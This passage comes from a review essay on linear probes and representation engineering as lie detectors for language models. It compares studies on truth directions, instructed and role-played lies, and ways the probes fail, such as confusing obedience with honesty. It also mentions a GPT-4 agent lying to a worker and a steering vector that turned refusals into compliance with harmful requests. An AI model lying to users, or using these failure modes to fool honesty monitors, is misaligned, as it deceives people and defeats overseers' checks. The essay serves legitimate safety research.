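| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

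The mass-mean direction from the city statements strongly affected labels for Spanish words, so the model apparently uses that direction, or something closely tied to it, when it classifies statements as true or false. This answers part of the objection about the uncle.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret. Its probes were trained on text with no true or false statements and were poor at classifying truth, yet shifting activations along this direction still had a sizeable effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability are so strongly correlated in the Spanish dataset, and they list the result among their unanswered questions. In another case, greater accuracy came with a smaller causal effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, mass-mean directions from "larger than" statements had effects of 0.71 and 0.79. Adding "smaller than" statements made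 the probe more accurate on the translations but reduced the effects to 0.26 and 0.53.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they studied only one family of models and that, because all their statements are uncontroversial, they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They also exclude deception from their definition of truth, as well as compliance, such as a model saying Paris is in Egypt because the prompt asked for a wrong answer. Their introduction mentions a GPT-4 agent that lied to a worker about being a robot, but none of their experiments test this kind of behavior.

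In *Inference-Time Intervention* (June 2023), Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard had already used truth directions to change a model's answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The attention mechanism in each layer consists of several heads, which move information between tokens separately. Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to every head in LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 pairs of questions and answers. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs.

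They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes. Each time the model generates a token, their method adjusts the output of those heads:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is a strength the user chooses. If θ has length 1, σ is 0.5 and α is 4, the head's output moves 2 units towards "truthful". The share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

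That is a large gain, but "I have no comment" counts as truthful on TruthfulQA, and Li and colleagues found that stronger interventions made answers less helpful. They don't claim that the method is "anywhere near sufficient" for ensuring truthful answers. They also stress that the benchmark covers only one aspect of truth, avoiding common human misconceptions.

"Inference-Time Intervention" (Li et al., 2023) reports a finding especially relevant to lie detection: the accuracy of a probe differed by 40 percentage points from that of LLaMA-7B's own answers. Li et al. interpret this as a gap between what the model "knows" and what it tells. Part of the gap may exist because the probe's task is easier. The probe judges an answer that somebody else has written, so guessing would be right about half the time, while the model has to avoid several tempting wrong answers. Even when the model's activations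 do encode the right answer, the model may be repeating a popular misconception rather than lying.

At the end of 2023, Liu, Casper and colleagues noted in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes tend to be more accurate than model outputs, and that this had led some researchers to conclude that models "lie". They investigated whether probes and outputs could disagree for other reasons. The answer matters for claim 3, that comparing the probe with the output catches lies, because a detector that treats every disagreement as a lie will flag a model as lying when it has only answered badly.

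### A second dimension

Marks and Tegmark showed that training on negated statements helps, but did not explain why. There might be one general truth direction that is hard to find from affirmative statements alone, or a separate direction for each type of statement. A lie detector would need a general direction, because nobody can collect training data for every type of statement.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found evidence for a general direction, accompanied by a second one that reverses under negation. They describe the activation *a* of a statement as

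*a* ≈ μ + τ *t*_G + τ *p* *t*_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction is *t*_G. Along the other direction, *t*_P, true affirmative statements lie further than false ones, but negation reverses the order. Suppose that *t*_G is (1, 0), *t*_P is (0, 1) and μ is zero:

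| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the first two rows uses both entries, with weights such as (1, 1), because both predict the label equally well there. On the negated statements the two entries cancel out, and the probe does no better than chance. If the second entry were twice as large, the probe would learn weights like (1, 2) and give the true negated statement a score of −3 and the false one a score of 3, which is worse than chance. This may be what happened to Levinstein and Herrmann's probes. Training on all four rows shows that only the first entry is reliable.

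Real activations fit this description well. In Llama 3 8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, for affirmative and negated statements together. After the researchers removed differences between topics and averaged the activations within each group of true or false statements, two directions accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variation. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" revealed no important third direction. Five other models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, had a similar structure.

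The model's activations also seem to contain other information that correlates with truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it didn't generalise to other topics. A probe trained on too few topics could easily pick up such a topic-specific feature. Bürger and colleagues say they have shown only that truth has at least two dimensions. They add that other kinds of statement might reveal more.

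### From facts to role-played lies

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from the general direction and a second number that indicates whether the statement contains a negation, since statements with and without negation need slightly different thresholds. They trained it only on simple factual statements, then tested it on lies that Llama 3 8B generated itself, using 26 role-playing scenarios from earlier work on lie detection by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent and a buyer asks about bugs. In the honest version, the house has no infestation. In the dishonest version, the house has hidden termites, the agent badly needs the sale, and the model denies knowing of any problem.

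| Method | Facts on unseen topics (%) | Role-played answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Mass-mean | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| CCS | 84.8 | 73 |

Logistic regression was as good as the new classifier on simple facts. The new classifier did better than logistic regression and CCS on the role-played answers and on statements joined by "and" or "or", which it had not seen in training. On the role-played answers, the results of the other two methods also varied a lot between training runs.

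This experiment comes much closer to claim 3 than any of the 2023 experiments on labelled statements. The prompt mentions the termites, so there is good reason to think the model has the correct information when the agent denies them. The classifier's training data also contained no lies. Bürger and colleagues wrote that their work brought general-purpose lie detection "within reach".

The test was small, though. The model wrote 208 answers, and the first author sorted them by hand. The reported accuracy covers only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, half of the total, but a working detector would also have to deal with the ambiguous answers. The lies and the truthful replies also came largely from different prompts, so a probe might score well by responding to the pressure in the termite scenario, or to the way the model plays a dishonest character, rather than to lying.

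Two years later, Bürger and other colleagues returned to this problem in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026). They asked three models to adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. If a model in this role asserts that the moon landings were staged, the statement is false, but the persona believes it. The researchers collected 8,916 answers from the models, had people review them, and applied eight probes from earlier work.

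Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods. They did particularly badly when the correct and incorrect answers both came from the same persona prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that current lie detection probes are "far from reliable", and that training data should separate truth from the concepts that usually accompany it. Levinstein and Herrmann made a similar point about labelled statements in 2023, though about negation rather than persona.

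### Whether the probes read beliefs

Other recent work on Levinstein and Herrmann's question about belief has had mixed results. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), for example, describes tests in which a statement follows premises that are either affirmed or negated. If a model believes the premises, its assessment of the statement should change to match. If a probe's readings aren't consistent in this way, it hasn't revealed a belief, however accurate it is on isolated facts.

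*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) claims that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness. This resembles Marks and Tegmark's "close association" feature. A model could recall a lot about Beijing and China while producing a false sentence about them, and a probe that measured recall would give that sentence a high score.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) is more favourable. It applies the four requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein later set out for a belief-like representation. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probe directions reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence that they use the information. Training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, but the paper argues that this is enough for beliefs on some philosophical accounts, including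 minimal functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its role in a system. A lie detector needs more coherence, because a moderately coherent probe sometimes marks both a statement and its negation as true. In those cases, comparing the probe's result with the model's output can't show whether the model lied.

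## Detecting prompted lies with representation engineering

A probe trained on labelled facts learns from sentences that people wrote, so its training involves no dishonesty by the model. In October 2023, Zou and colleagues tried to find honesty itself in a chat model's activations. They told the model to act as an honest or a dishonest person and recorded how its activations differed. They then used the difference to build what they called a lie detector, which scored each token of a reply.

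### How the method finds a direction for honesty

Representation engineering (RepE) handles concepts, such as truthfulness, differently from functions, which are things a model does, such as lying. To read a concept, the researcher asks the model about it. For truthfulness, the prompt contains a question and an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The activations at the last token serve as the model's assessment. To read a function, the researcher needs two prompts, one that calls for the function and one that doesn't.

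For honesty, one prompt is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other says "a dishonest person" instead. The same statement follows both, written as if the model were saying it. Zou and colleagues used only true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's true-false dataset and recorded the activations at successive points in each one. After "The earth orbits the", a model playing an honest person might be about to write "sun", while one playing a dishonest person might be about to write "moon", so the activations can differ even though the statement so far is the same.

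The method subtracts the "dishonest" activation from the "honest" one in each pair and reverses the sign of every second difference. It then uses PCA to find the direction along which the results vary most. This direction is the reading vector. Reversing the signs matters because PCA normally subtracts the average first. In this invented example, the first entry depends on the instruction and the second on something irrelevant:

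| Pair | Honest minus dishonest | After subtracting the average | With every second sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (−2, −0.5) |
| 3 | (2, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| 4 | (2, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (−2, 0.5) |

Without the reversal, the instruction has the same effect in every pair, so subtracting the average removes it and PCA returns the irrelevant entry. With the reversal, the average is already zero and the first entry varies most, so PCA returns the direction (1, 0).

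Multiplying the reading vector *v* by a new activation *h*, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives an honesty score. The lie detector reverses the sign and sums over the middle 20 layers, where the readings were strongest:

lie score = −(v₁ · h₁ + v₂ · h₂ + … + v₂₀ · h₂₀)

Unlike CCS, this doesn't require a contrast pair for each new question, so it can score ordinary text one token at a time. Zou and colleagues describe their procedure as unsupervised because nobody has to label the statements as true or false. But the two instructions work much like labels, and the researchers also use labels to decide which end of a direction is which.

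### One measured result and several illustrations

The reading vector could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a held-out example came with the honest or the dishonest instruction. This is the only accuracy figure that Zou and colleagues give for their honesty vector, and it doesn't measure how often the detector catches lies. Because the same true statement followed both instructions, a probe could succeed just by picking up traces of the word "dishonest" from earlier in the prompt.

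The evidence on lies themselves consists of examples. Zou and colleagues compared two replies from Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chatbot, which had not been instructed to be honest or dishonest in either case. In one scenario, the model had copied a friend's homework and said it would confess to the teacher. In the other, it had killed someone, didn't want to get caught, and said it would tell the police it had acted in self-defence. The detector showed much more dishonest activity in the second reply, as a lie detector should, but the difference could come from the topic, since one reply is about homework and the other about killing.

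In a longer example, the model plays a student who got a D− and secretly threw out the teacher's gradebook. The teacher now asks each student to report their own grade. The model first says it would admit to the D−. Zou and colleagues looked at the probabilities it gave to each letter at that point:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 11.6% | 37.3% | 39.8% |

D was the most likely single letter, but the other three had a combined probability of about 60%, so sampling from the four letters would have overstated the grade more often than not. Zou and colleagues conclude that the output may not fully reflect a model's "underlying thought processes". When the user adds that the student needs to avoid a bad grade, the model's answer is that it would claim a B+, and the lie score rises.

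The B+ reply goes on to say "This is a lie", so a reader wouldn't need a detector. The model is also telling the user accurately what the student would do, and the lie would deceive only the imaginary teacher. These examples suggest that the signal carries over from instructed dishonesty to stories about dishonesty, but they don't show that it works when a model lies to its user.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. Their detector also responded to hallucinations, where a model makes up information it doesn't have, and to phrases that only discuss lying, such as "say that I did better". A similar indicator for immorality responded to "use the gun" in a harmless reply, and they took this as a sign that it may not reliably track intent. They left a comprehensive evaluation of the lie detector to future research. None of the examples involves a model deceiving its developers,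 although an appendix connects RepE to that problem.

### What the TruthfulQA gap means

Zou and colleagues also claimed to have found dishonesty in models that had not been told to lie. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32.3% accuracy under the standard method, which counts the answer a model gives the highest probability as its choice. Selecting answers with a reading vector for truthfulness gave average accuracies between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which examples the researchers used to find the vector.

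Zou and colleagues inferred from this gap that the standard scores were low largely because the models "knowingly" gave answers that departed from their internal concept of truth. They called this dishonest because, under their definitions, a false answer can come only from dishonesty or a lack of ability.

But the two methods differ in more than whether they look inside the model. The reading-vector prompt asks how truthful an answer is, while standard scoring measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. Zou and colleagues tried asking for truthfulness without reading the activations. They had the model rate each answer on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high", and used the probabilities it gave to the seven ratings. The table uses the reading vector with the best average:

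| Model | Standard scoring (%) | Asking for a rating (%) | Reading vector (%) | Share of the gap closed by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 58.2 | 4% |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 79% |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 69.8 | 73% |
| Average | 32.3 | 47.2 | 60.7 | 52% |

Asking the two larger models a plain question closes about three-quarters of the gap. Their answers then include most of what they represent as true, so it is hard to describe them as hiding it. The 7B model's activations, however, contained a lot of information that appeared in neither kind of output, though this could be because a small model is bad at using a rating scale.

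Text probability also depends on things unrelated to truth. An answer's score is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a false answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and a true answer has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The products are 0.3³ = 0.027 and 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017, so the false answer scores higher because it is shorter. The method only compares answers that somebody else wrote, so the model doesn't have to generate the highest-scoring answer itself.

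Other results in the paper further weaken the inference. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, the reading vector averaged 60.3% and the models' own answers 49.5%. The gap was similar on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions. Most people wouldn't take these gaps as evidence that the models were lying. Reading vectors seem to be more accurate than a model's answers even when there is no popular falsehood to repeat, so some of the TruthfulQA gap probably has the same cause.

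The figures also depend on choices the researchers made with labelled examples. In the 13B model, the reading vector scored 54.2% at the layer they chose using a handful of these examples, compared with 64.2% at the best layer. Zou and colleagues note that with so few examples, PCA sometimes finds a superficial feature instead of the intended one. Still, the reading vector beat standard scoring in every model, so the activations do contain information that standard scoring misses, though it is disputed whether to call the difference dishonesty.

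### Prompts that mislead the probe

A lie detector is only useful if its reading stays put when the output goes wrong. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues tested this by adding a randomly chosen opinion to the prompt, such as "I think the amount of truthfulness in the scenario is low", followed by a request for the model's own view. Language models tend to agree with users, a habit known as sycophancy. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA before and after this change, with the reading vector applied at two different tokens:

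| Model | Asking for a rating (%) | Reading vector, last token (%) | Reading vector, "ful" in "truthfulness" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32.2 → 27.3 | 53.9 → 37.9 | 52.4 → 51.8 |
| 13B | 50.3 → 39.5 | 49.7 → 37.8 | 50.6 → 50.6 |
| 70B | 59.2 → 48.2 | 64.3 → 58.1 | 60.4 → 56.6 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the misleading prompts affect reading vectors less than they affect the model's ratings. At the last token, which RepE uses by default, this is true only of the 70B model. The user's opinion lowered the reading vector's accuracy by 16 points in the 7B model and about 12 in the 13B model, more than it lowered the accuracy of the ratings. In the 13B model, the reading vector was then slightly less accurate than asking the model.

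At the token "ful", slightly earlier in the prompt, the reading barely moved in the two smaller models. This may be because the last token, which comes just before the model gives its rating, carries more information about what the model will say. CCS had shown a similar pattern in UnifiedQA, where encoder readings were more robust than decoder readings. An investigator can avoid the problem by reading the right token, but has to know which one that is before the model is misled.

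### What steering adds

The results so far show only that the readings correlate with honesty or truth. To test for a causal effect, Zou and colleagues added or subtracted the honesty vector from a model's activations while it was writing. When asked for a fact about the world, the model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but after the researchers subtracted the vector, it claimed that the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the vector made a model tell the truth even when its prompt told it to lie. The paper reports success "in all cases" but doesn't give a number.

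The researchers tested several methods for shifting a model's activations on TruthfulQA. A reading vector pushes every activation in the same direction. A contrast vector is computed for each question by running it once with "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference in activations is then added. A third method, LoRRA, trains a small set of extra weights to produce a similar shift without the additional runs.

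| Method | 7B accuracy (%) | 13B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The paper's introduction highlights the contrast vector's 18.1-point gain in the 13B model. The plain reading vector, which is closest to what the lie detector uses, gained only 3.1 and 6.5 points. It also came from different prompts than the lie detector's vector, with ordinary user instructions in place of true statements. The table is therefore good evidence that activations related to truthfulness affect a model's answers, but it provides little evidence about the lie detector's own vector.

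Steering also can't show what a direction represents. In another experiment, the 13B model refused all 500 harmful requests in a set, then complied with all of them after Zou and colleagues added a vector for happiness. This doesn't mean the happiness vector represents willingness to help with harmful requests. Similarly, a vector that makes a model say false things might represent playing a character or getting ready to disobey.

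A direction that reads a concept accurately also may not steer the model well. The researchers compared ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it. The direction from logistic regression gave the most accurate readings, but steering with it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. The vector from a pair of opposite words read and steered well, but removing it hardly reduced accuracy, so accuracy depended little on it. The researchers did not run this removal test on the honesty vector.

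### Where Llama 2 turns a true answer into a false one

A month later, three of the RepE researchers looked for the part of a model that produces instructed lies. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to lie about statements from the true-false dataset. To exclude mistakes, they kept only statements that the 7-billion-parameter version had classified correctly with a probability above 0.85.

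They counted the model as dishonest if its accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing. To be wrong almost every time, a model has to work out the right answer and then give the other one. Most early studies had a weaker check that the model had the information it contradicted. With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% of the time when told to lie.

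When told to lie, the model tended to start with "False" whether or not the statement was true. To make it lie consistently, the researchers wrote the start of its reply, using phrases such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". Another prompt didn't mention lying and told the model to say "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. This could have helped separate lying from swapping two words, but the model mostly didn't follow the instruction and labeled 81% to 91% of science facts correctly.

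Campbell and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head under an honest prompt and tested the probes under a lying prompt. Up to the middle layers, some probes reached about 90% accuracy, so the model represented truth similarly under both prompts. After about layer 23 of 80, accuracy fell to as low as 10% for many probes, and the directions for the two prompts were nearly opposite.

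An accuracy of 10% means that the activations still separate true statements from false ones, but with the two sides swapped. Suppose the model is told to lie about "Paris is in France" and answers "False". An early probe classifies the statement as true, which contradicts the answer and exposes the lie. A late probe classifies it as false, which matches the answer, so comparing probe and output, as claim 3 requires, would miss the lie.

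To find out which layers mattered, the researchers copied activations from a run with the honest prompt into a run with the lying prompt. Copying the attention activations in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They used 50 science facts to select 46 attention heads in those layers, 0.9% of all the heads in the model. Copying only these heads' activations raised accuracy on the science facts from 4.4% to 83.0%, compared with 96.2% for the honest prompt. With the same prompts, accuracy rose to only 40.2% for inventions and 46.0% for chemical elements. With one other lying prompt, copying these activations restored nearly all the honest accuracy on every topic.

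Copying in the other direction made the honest model give wrong answers. Campbell and colleagues also erased linear information about truth from five layers at a time. Erasing it from layers 19 to 23 was among the changes that most affected accuracy. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the heads are involved in prompted lying.

It is less clear what the copied activations do. They come from a run in which the model was about to answer correctly, so they might carry the correct answer itself rather than a general switch between honesty and lying. Campbell and colleagues say that the flip might concern truth, intent, the words of the answer or "some inscrutable abstraction". They call their set-up a toy scenario because realistic lies involve more than a one-word wrong answer.

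### Whether the detector fires only on lies

Zou and colleagues had shown examples in which their detector responded to lies, but had done little to test how often it responded to anything else. In 2024, a researcher built a similar detector for Mistral 7B and tested it on several kinds of ordinary requests. This version learned how much weight to give each layer instead of weighting them all equally.

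The detector identified requested lies well. On a scale from 0 (dishonest) to 1 (honest), about three-quarters of the tokens in lies scored below 0.1, and about three-quarters of those in facts scored above 0.8. It also flagged made-up answers to unanswerable questions, such as what goes into a "Grinmoss Potion". Some apparent errors were actually correct scores. For example, when asked to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works, the model described them accurately, and the detector marked the reply as honest.

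But the detector also responded to fiction, correct reasoning and correct code. It responded strongly to a program that printed "do as i say" ten times, and much less to one that printed "hello world", a phrase used in many programming tutorials. A subtraction problem about dollars gave a different result from the same problem about made-up "qubiots". The detector also reacted when the model answered "No" to "Do you like dogs?", but not when it answered "Yes". The researcher suggested that it might be detecting whenever the model was doing something other than recalling familiar facts.

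That would explain why it detected lies, since a lie is also not a recalled fact. It would also make the detector useless for monitoring a chatbot that spends much of its time writing code. Adding examples of fiction to the training data stopped the detector from firing on fiction, but only with logistic regression, because PCA picked up the large stylistic differences between stories and lies. The retrained detector still fired on reasoning and code.

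These tests were small and used prompts written by GPT-4, and the results didn't hold for every model. On Microsoft's Phi-3, the detector mostly didn't flag fiction, reasoning or code, but it also missed made-up answers. Detectors built the same way can therefore have opposite faults in different models, so each new model would require retesting.

### Honest answers that look disobedient

In their 2026 persona study, von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes, including the RepE probe, to determine more precisely what the probes fail to distinguish from truth. The 15 personas included real-world people, such as a flat-earther or an astrologer; fictional characters, such as a party member from Orwell's *1984*; and historical figures, such as a medieval physician. Each persona answered about 100 questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality.

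The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a normal assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers checked for consistency by asking each question five times without the persona. Under this rule, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the earth is flat, even though the persona is sincere. The researchers chose the rule for safety reasons, because a false answer can mislead a user whatever the reason for it. Someone who defines lying by the persona's beliefs would count the same answers as honest and would want a detector not to flag them.

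The researchers tested the probes on each answer after its original prompt, and then on true and false answers that followed the same persona prompt, where recognising the prompt couldn't help. Three further tests set truth against something that often accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more likely than the right one.
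- In the persona-belief test, the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the model must answer in square brackets. When asked for 7 + 6, the right answer breaks this rule, "(13)", while a wrong one follows it, "[11]".

The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. Guessing would score 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe ranked the answers almost exactly backwards.

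| Probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| RepE-style pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Labelled facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
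| The study's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The RepE probe was somewhat less accurate when both answers followed the same prompt, but it still performed well above chance. A private false belief caused no errors. Its worst result by far was on compliance, where it nearly always rated the wrong answer in the correct brackets as more honest.

The way RepE builds its training pairs may explain this. Both members of a pair contain the same true statement, which follows the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person" but breaks the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person". The honest examples in the training data are therefore also the obedient ones. If the reading vector picked up obedience along with honesty, it would misjudge exactly the cases in the compliance test. It could also miss lies that a model tells because it was instructed to.

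This can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained on other kinds of data failed the compliance test too. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that developers train chat models to be honest, so a dishonest answer normally breaks the rules the model has learned. They trained their new probe partly on questions where the instructions require a false answer, which separates truth from obedience. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since they designed its training data to remove those confusions. Its result with the same persona prompt is more impressive, because the training data contained no such personas.

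The older probes also failed on two of Google's Gemma models, often by a wider margin. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three extra tests but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt. Something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have caused this failure. Von Klinski and colleagues expect many more such confounds, some of which could make their own probe fail.

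## How confidently the claims were made, and for what time horizon

How far the later failures count against the early claims depends on whether each group was proposing a tool for current chatbots or a method for future models. A detector that misclassifies ordinary code as lying is no use for monitoring a chatbot today. The same error matters less for a proposal to read some future model, because researchers would still have time to fix it.

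A probe is a near-term tool if its designers offered it for monitoring models that already existed. Such a tool needs a measured error rate on the kind of text it will monitor. A probe is a research bet if its value depends on hypotheses about future models that its designers spelled out. Those hypotheses need to be plausible, with some early signs that they hold. Some papers claimed only a finding, such as that models represent truth along a direction in their activations, and a finding has to hold up on other models and data.

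The table applies this rule to the main works. Its numbers refer to the four claims: (1) a direction in the model's activations separates true statements from false ones, (2) this direction tracks what the model takes to be true, (3) comparing the probe's reading with the model's output catches lies, and (4) this still works when the model has a reason to hide what it takes to be true.

| Source | Date | Strongest claim | Main caveat | Claims asserted | Claims tested | Horizon |
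|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | December 2022 | "An initial step toward discovering what language models know" | No test on models that actively lie | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 as possibilities | 1; 2 in part | Research bet, based on a finding about present models |
| Burns's companion post | December 2022 | Unsupervised methods could recover the beliefs of models that know more than people | The paper doesn't show that present models have beliefs | 1 for present models; 2 for future ones, if his hypotheses hold | None (no new experiments) | Research bet |
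| Azaria and Mitchell | April 2023 | A model's internal state "knows when it's lying" (the title) | In long answers, activations also reflect earlier sentences | 1; 2 and 3 in the title | 1 | Near-term tool for flagging inaccurate text |
| Zou and colleagues | October 2023 | "We now have traction on deceptive alignment" | A comprehensive evaluation of the lie detector is left to future research | 1 to 4 | 1; 2 in part; 3 through examples | Near-term tool, with claims about future models |
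| Marks and Tegmark | October 2023 | Large enough models represent the truth of factual statements along a direction | The data can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" | 1, and that models use the direction | Both | Finding |

All five works assert claim 1, and the four with experiments tested it. Burns and colleagues raised claim 4 as a possibility, and Zou and colleagues wrote as if they had already made progress on it. Neither group tested a model that had a reason to hide anything from its developers.

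### What the CCS paper and its companion post promised

Burns and colleagues formally set themselves the modest task of answering yes-no questions correctly from a model's activations. Success at this supports claim 1. Their motivation, however, was to find out what a model knows, which is claim 2. The introduction puts "beliefs" and "knowledge" in quotation marks when describing what they are looking for. The title and abstract use "latent knowledge" without quotation marks, so someone who read only the abstract could easily take claim 2 as part of the result.

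The abstract includes the words "initial step". The introduction to the misleading-prefix test is even more cautious, describing the test as an initial proof of concept that CCS "can make progress" towards the goal. The researchers wanted a method that would still work once questions became too hard for human supervisors. The paper doesn't present CCS as a product for monitoring chatbots.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" depended on unproven hypotheses, most of which Burns set out in a companion post. He put the odds that the main hypothesis was true at about 75–80% and listed what the paper had not shown. Anyone who read both documents in December 2022 would have known that nobody had a working lie detector.

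Burns thought alignment researchers had neglected unsupervised methods because getting a model to be honest without human supervision seemed impossible. In the post's boldest statement, he wrote that the paper showed this intuition to be "basically incorrect". The commenter who appears to be Paul Christiano called this "kind of an overstatement". He thought the important question was how simply a model represents truth, and he saw consistency mainly as a way to check a probe. He also thought that if a method performed well only when given labels, researchers should assume it had overfitted to them.

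### Titles, findings and citations

Azaria and Mitchell were less careful in their title than in their text. Their experiments were much better suited to flagging inaccurate sentences than to detecting lies, though a probe that only flags inaccuracies could still be useful. Zou and colleagues described the work that way six months later, as a method for identifying whether a statement is truthful, which people could apply to hallucinations.

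Other researchers were more cautious. Marks and Tegmark excluded deception from their definition of truth, Li and colleagues said their intervention was far from sufficient for truthful answers, and Campbell and colleagues called their set-up for instructed lying a toy scenario. Their work supports the idea that models represent truth in a readable form, but none of them offered a lie detector.

Caveats can also get lost when one paper cites another. Zou and colleagues summarised the CCS paper as demonstrating that models "often know the true answer even when they generate incorrect outputs". Burns and colleagues had made a research bet about latent knowledge, but had not claimed to establish this about present models. Their misleading prefix had seriously affected the answers of only one of six models, and Burns denied in his post that the paper showed existing models to have beliefs in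 a very meaningful sense.

### Why representation engineering looked ready to use

Zou and colleagues had a reason to expect results soon. Most attempts at the time to understand how neural networks work internally used mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network through its neurons and the circuits they form. Finding a circuit takes considerable manual effort, and Zou and colleagues doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle. They cited experiments in which networks still worked surprisingly well after researchers removed entire layers.

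Representation engineering looks for a concept in the activity of many neurons at once instead of tracing the connections between them, much as some neuroscientists study populations of brain cells rather than their wiring. The long-term goal of mechanistic interpretability is to understand networks well enough to make them safer, and Zou and colleagues wrote that many aspects of this goal "can be addressed today" with their approach.

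Skipping the mechanism causes a problem when the concept is honesty. If researchers knew how a model produces a lie, they could work out in which situations a given signal should appear. A reading vector is just a difference between two sets of activations, and only further tests can show what else produces the same difference. A top-down method therefore needs a broader evaluation than one that starts from the mechanism, and the lie detector lacked one.

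In the October 2023 version of the paper, some claims about lie detection are more confident than the evidence supports. After comparing the activations for one honest and one dishonest reply, Zou and colleagues wrote that the contrast suggested the "potential utility" of the technique for lie detection. They then built a detector, showed it working on a few longer examples, and left a comprehensive evaluation to future research. The next subsection begins "Given that we can use representations for lie detection", and the introduction claims that they can "detect and control whether a model is lying" in a wide range of situations. The steering experiments support the claim about control, but the evidence for detection is still only a handful of examples.

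Zou and colleagues also interpreted those examples generously. The detector responded to mere talk about lying, which someone testing a tool would count as a false alarm. They said that such observations "enhance our confidence" that the vector corresponds to dishonest thought processes, although they added that the same observations complicate lie detection. The two statements are compatible, because a vector related to the topic of dishonesty should respond to talk about lying, so it can't be used to distinguish a lie from a discussion of lying.

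### The link to future models

Zou and colleagues suggested that models might become less honest as they grow. When three Llama 2 chat models were asked to rate how truthful an answer was, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose with model size, but accuracy under standard scoring did not. Zou and colleagues reasoned that the two scores should rise together if honesty stayed constant.

This is weak evidence for a trend because it comes from three models in one family, and standard scoring can fall behind for reasons other than dishonesty. A larger model predicts human text better, so it may give a popular misconception a higher probability just because people write it often.

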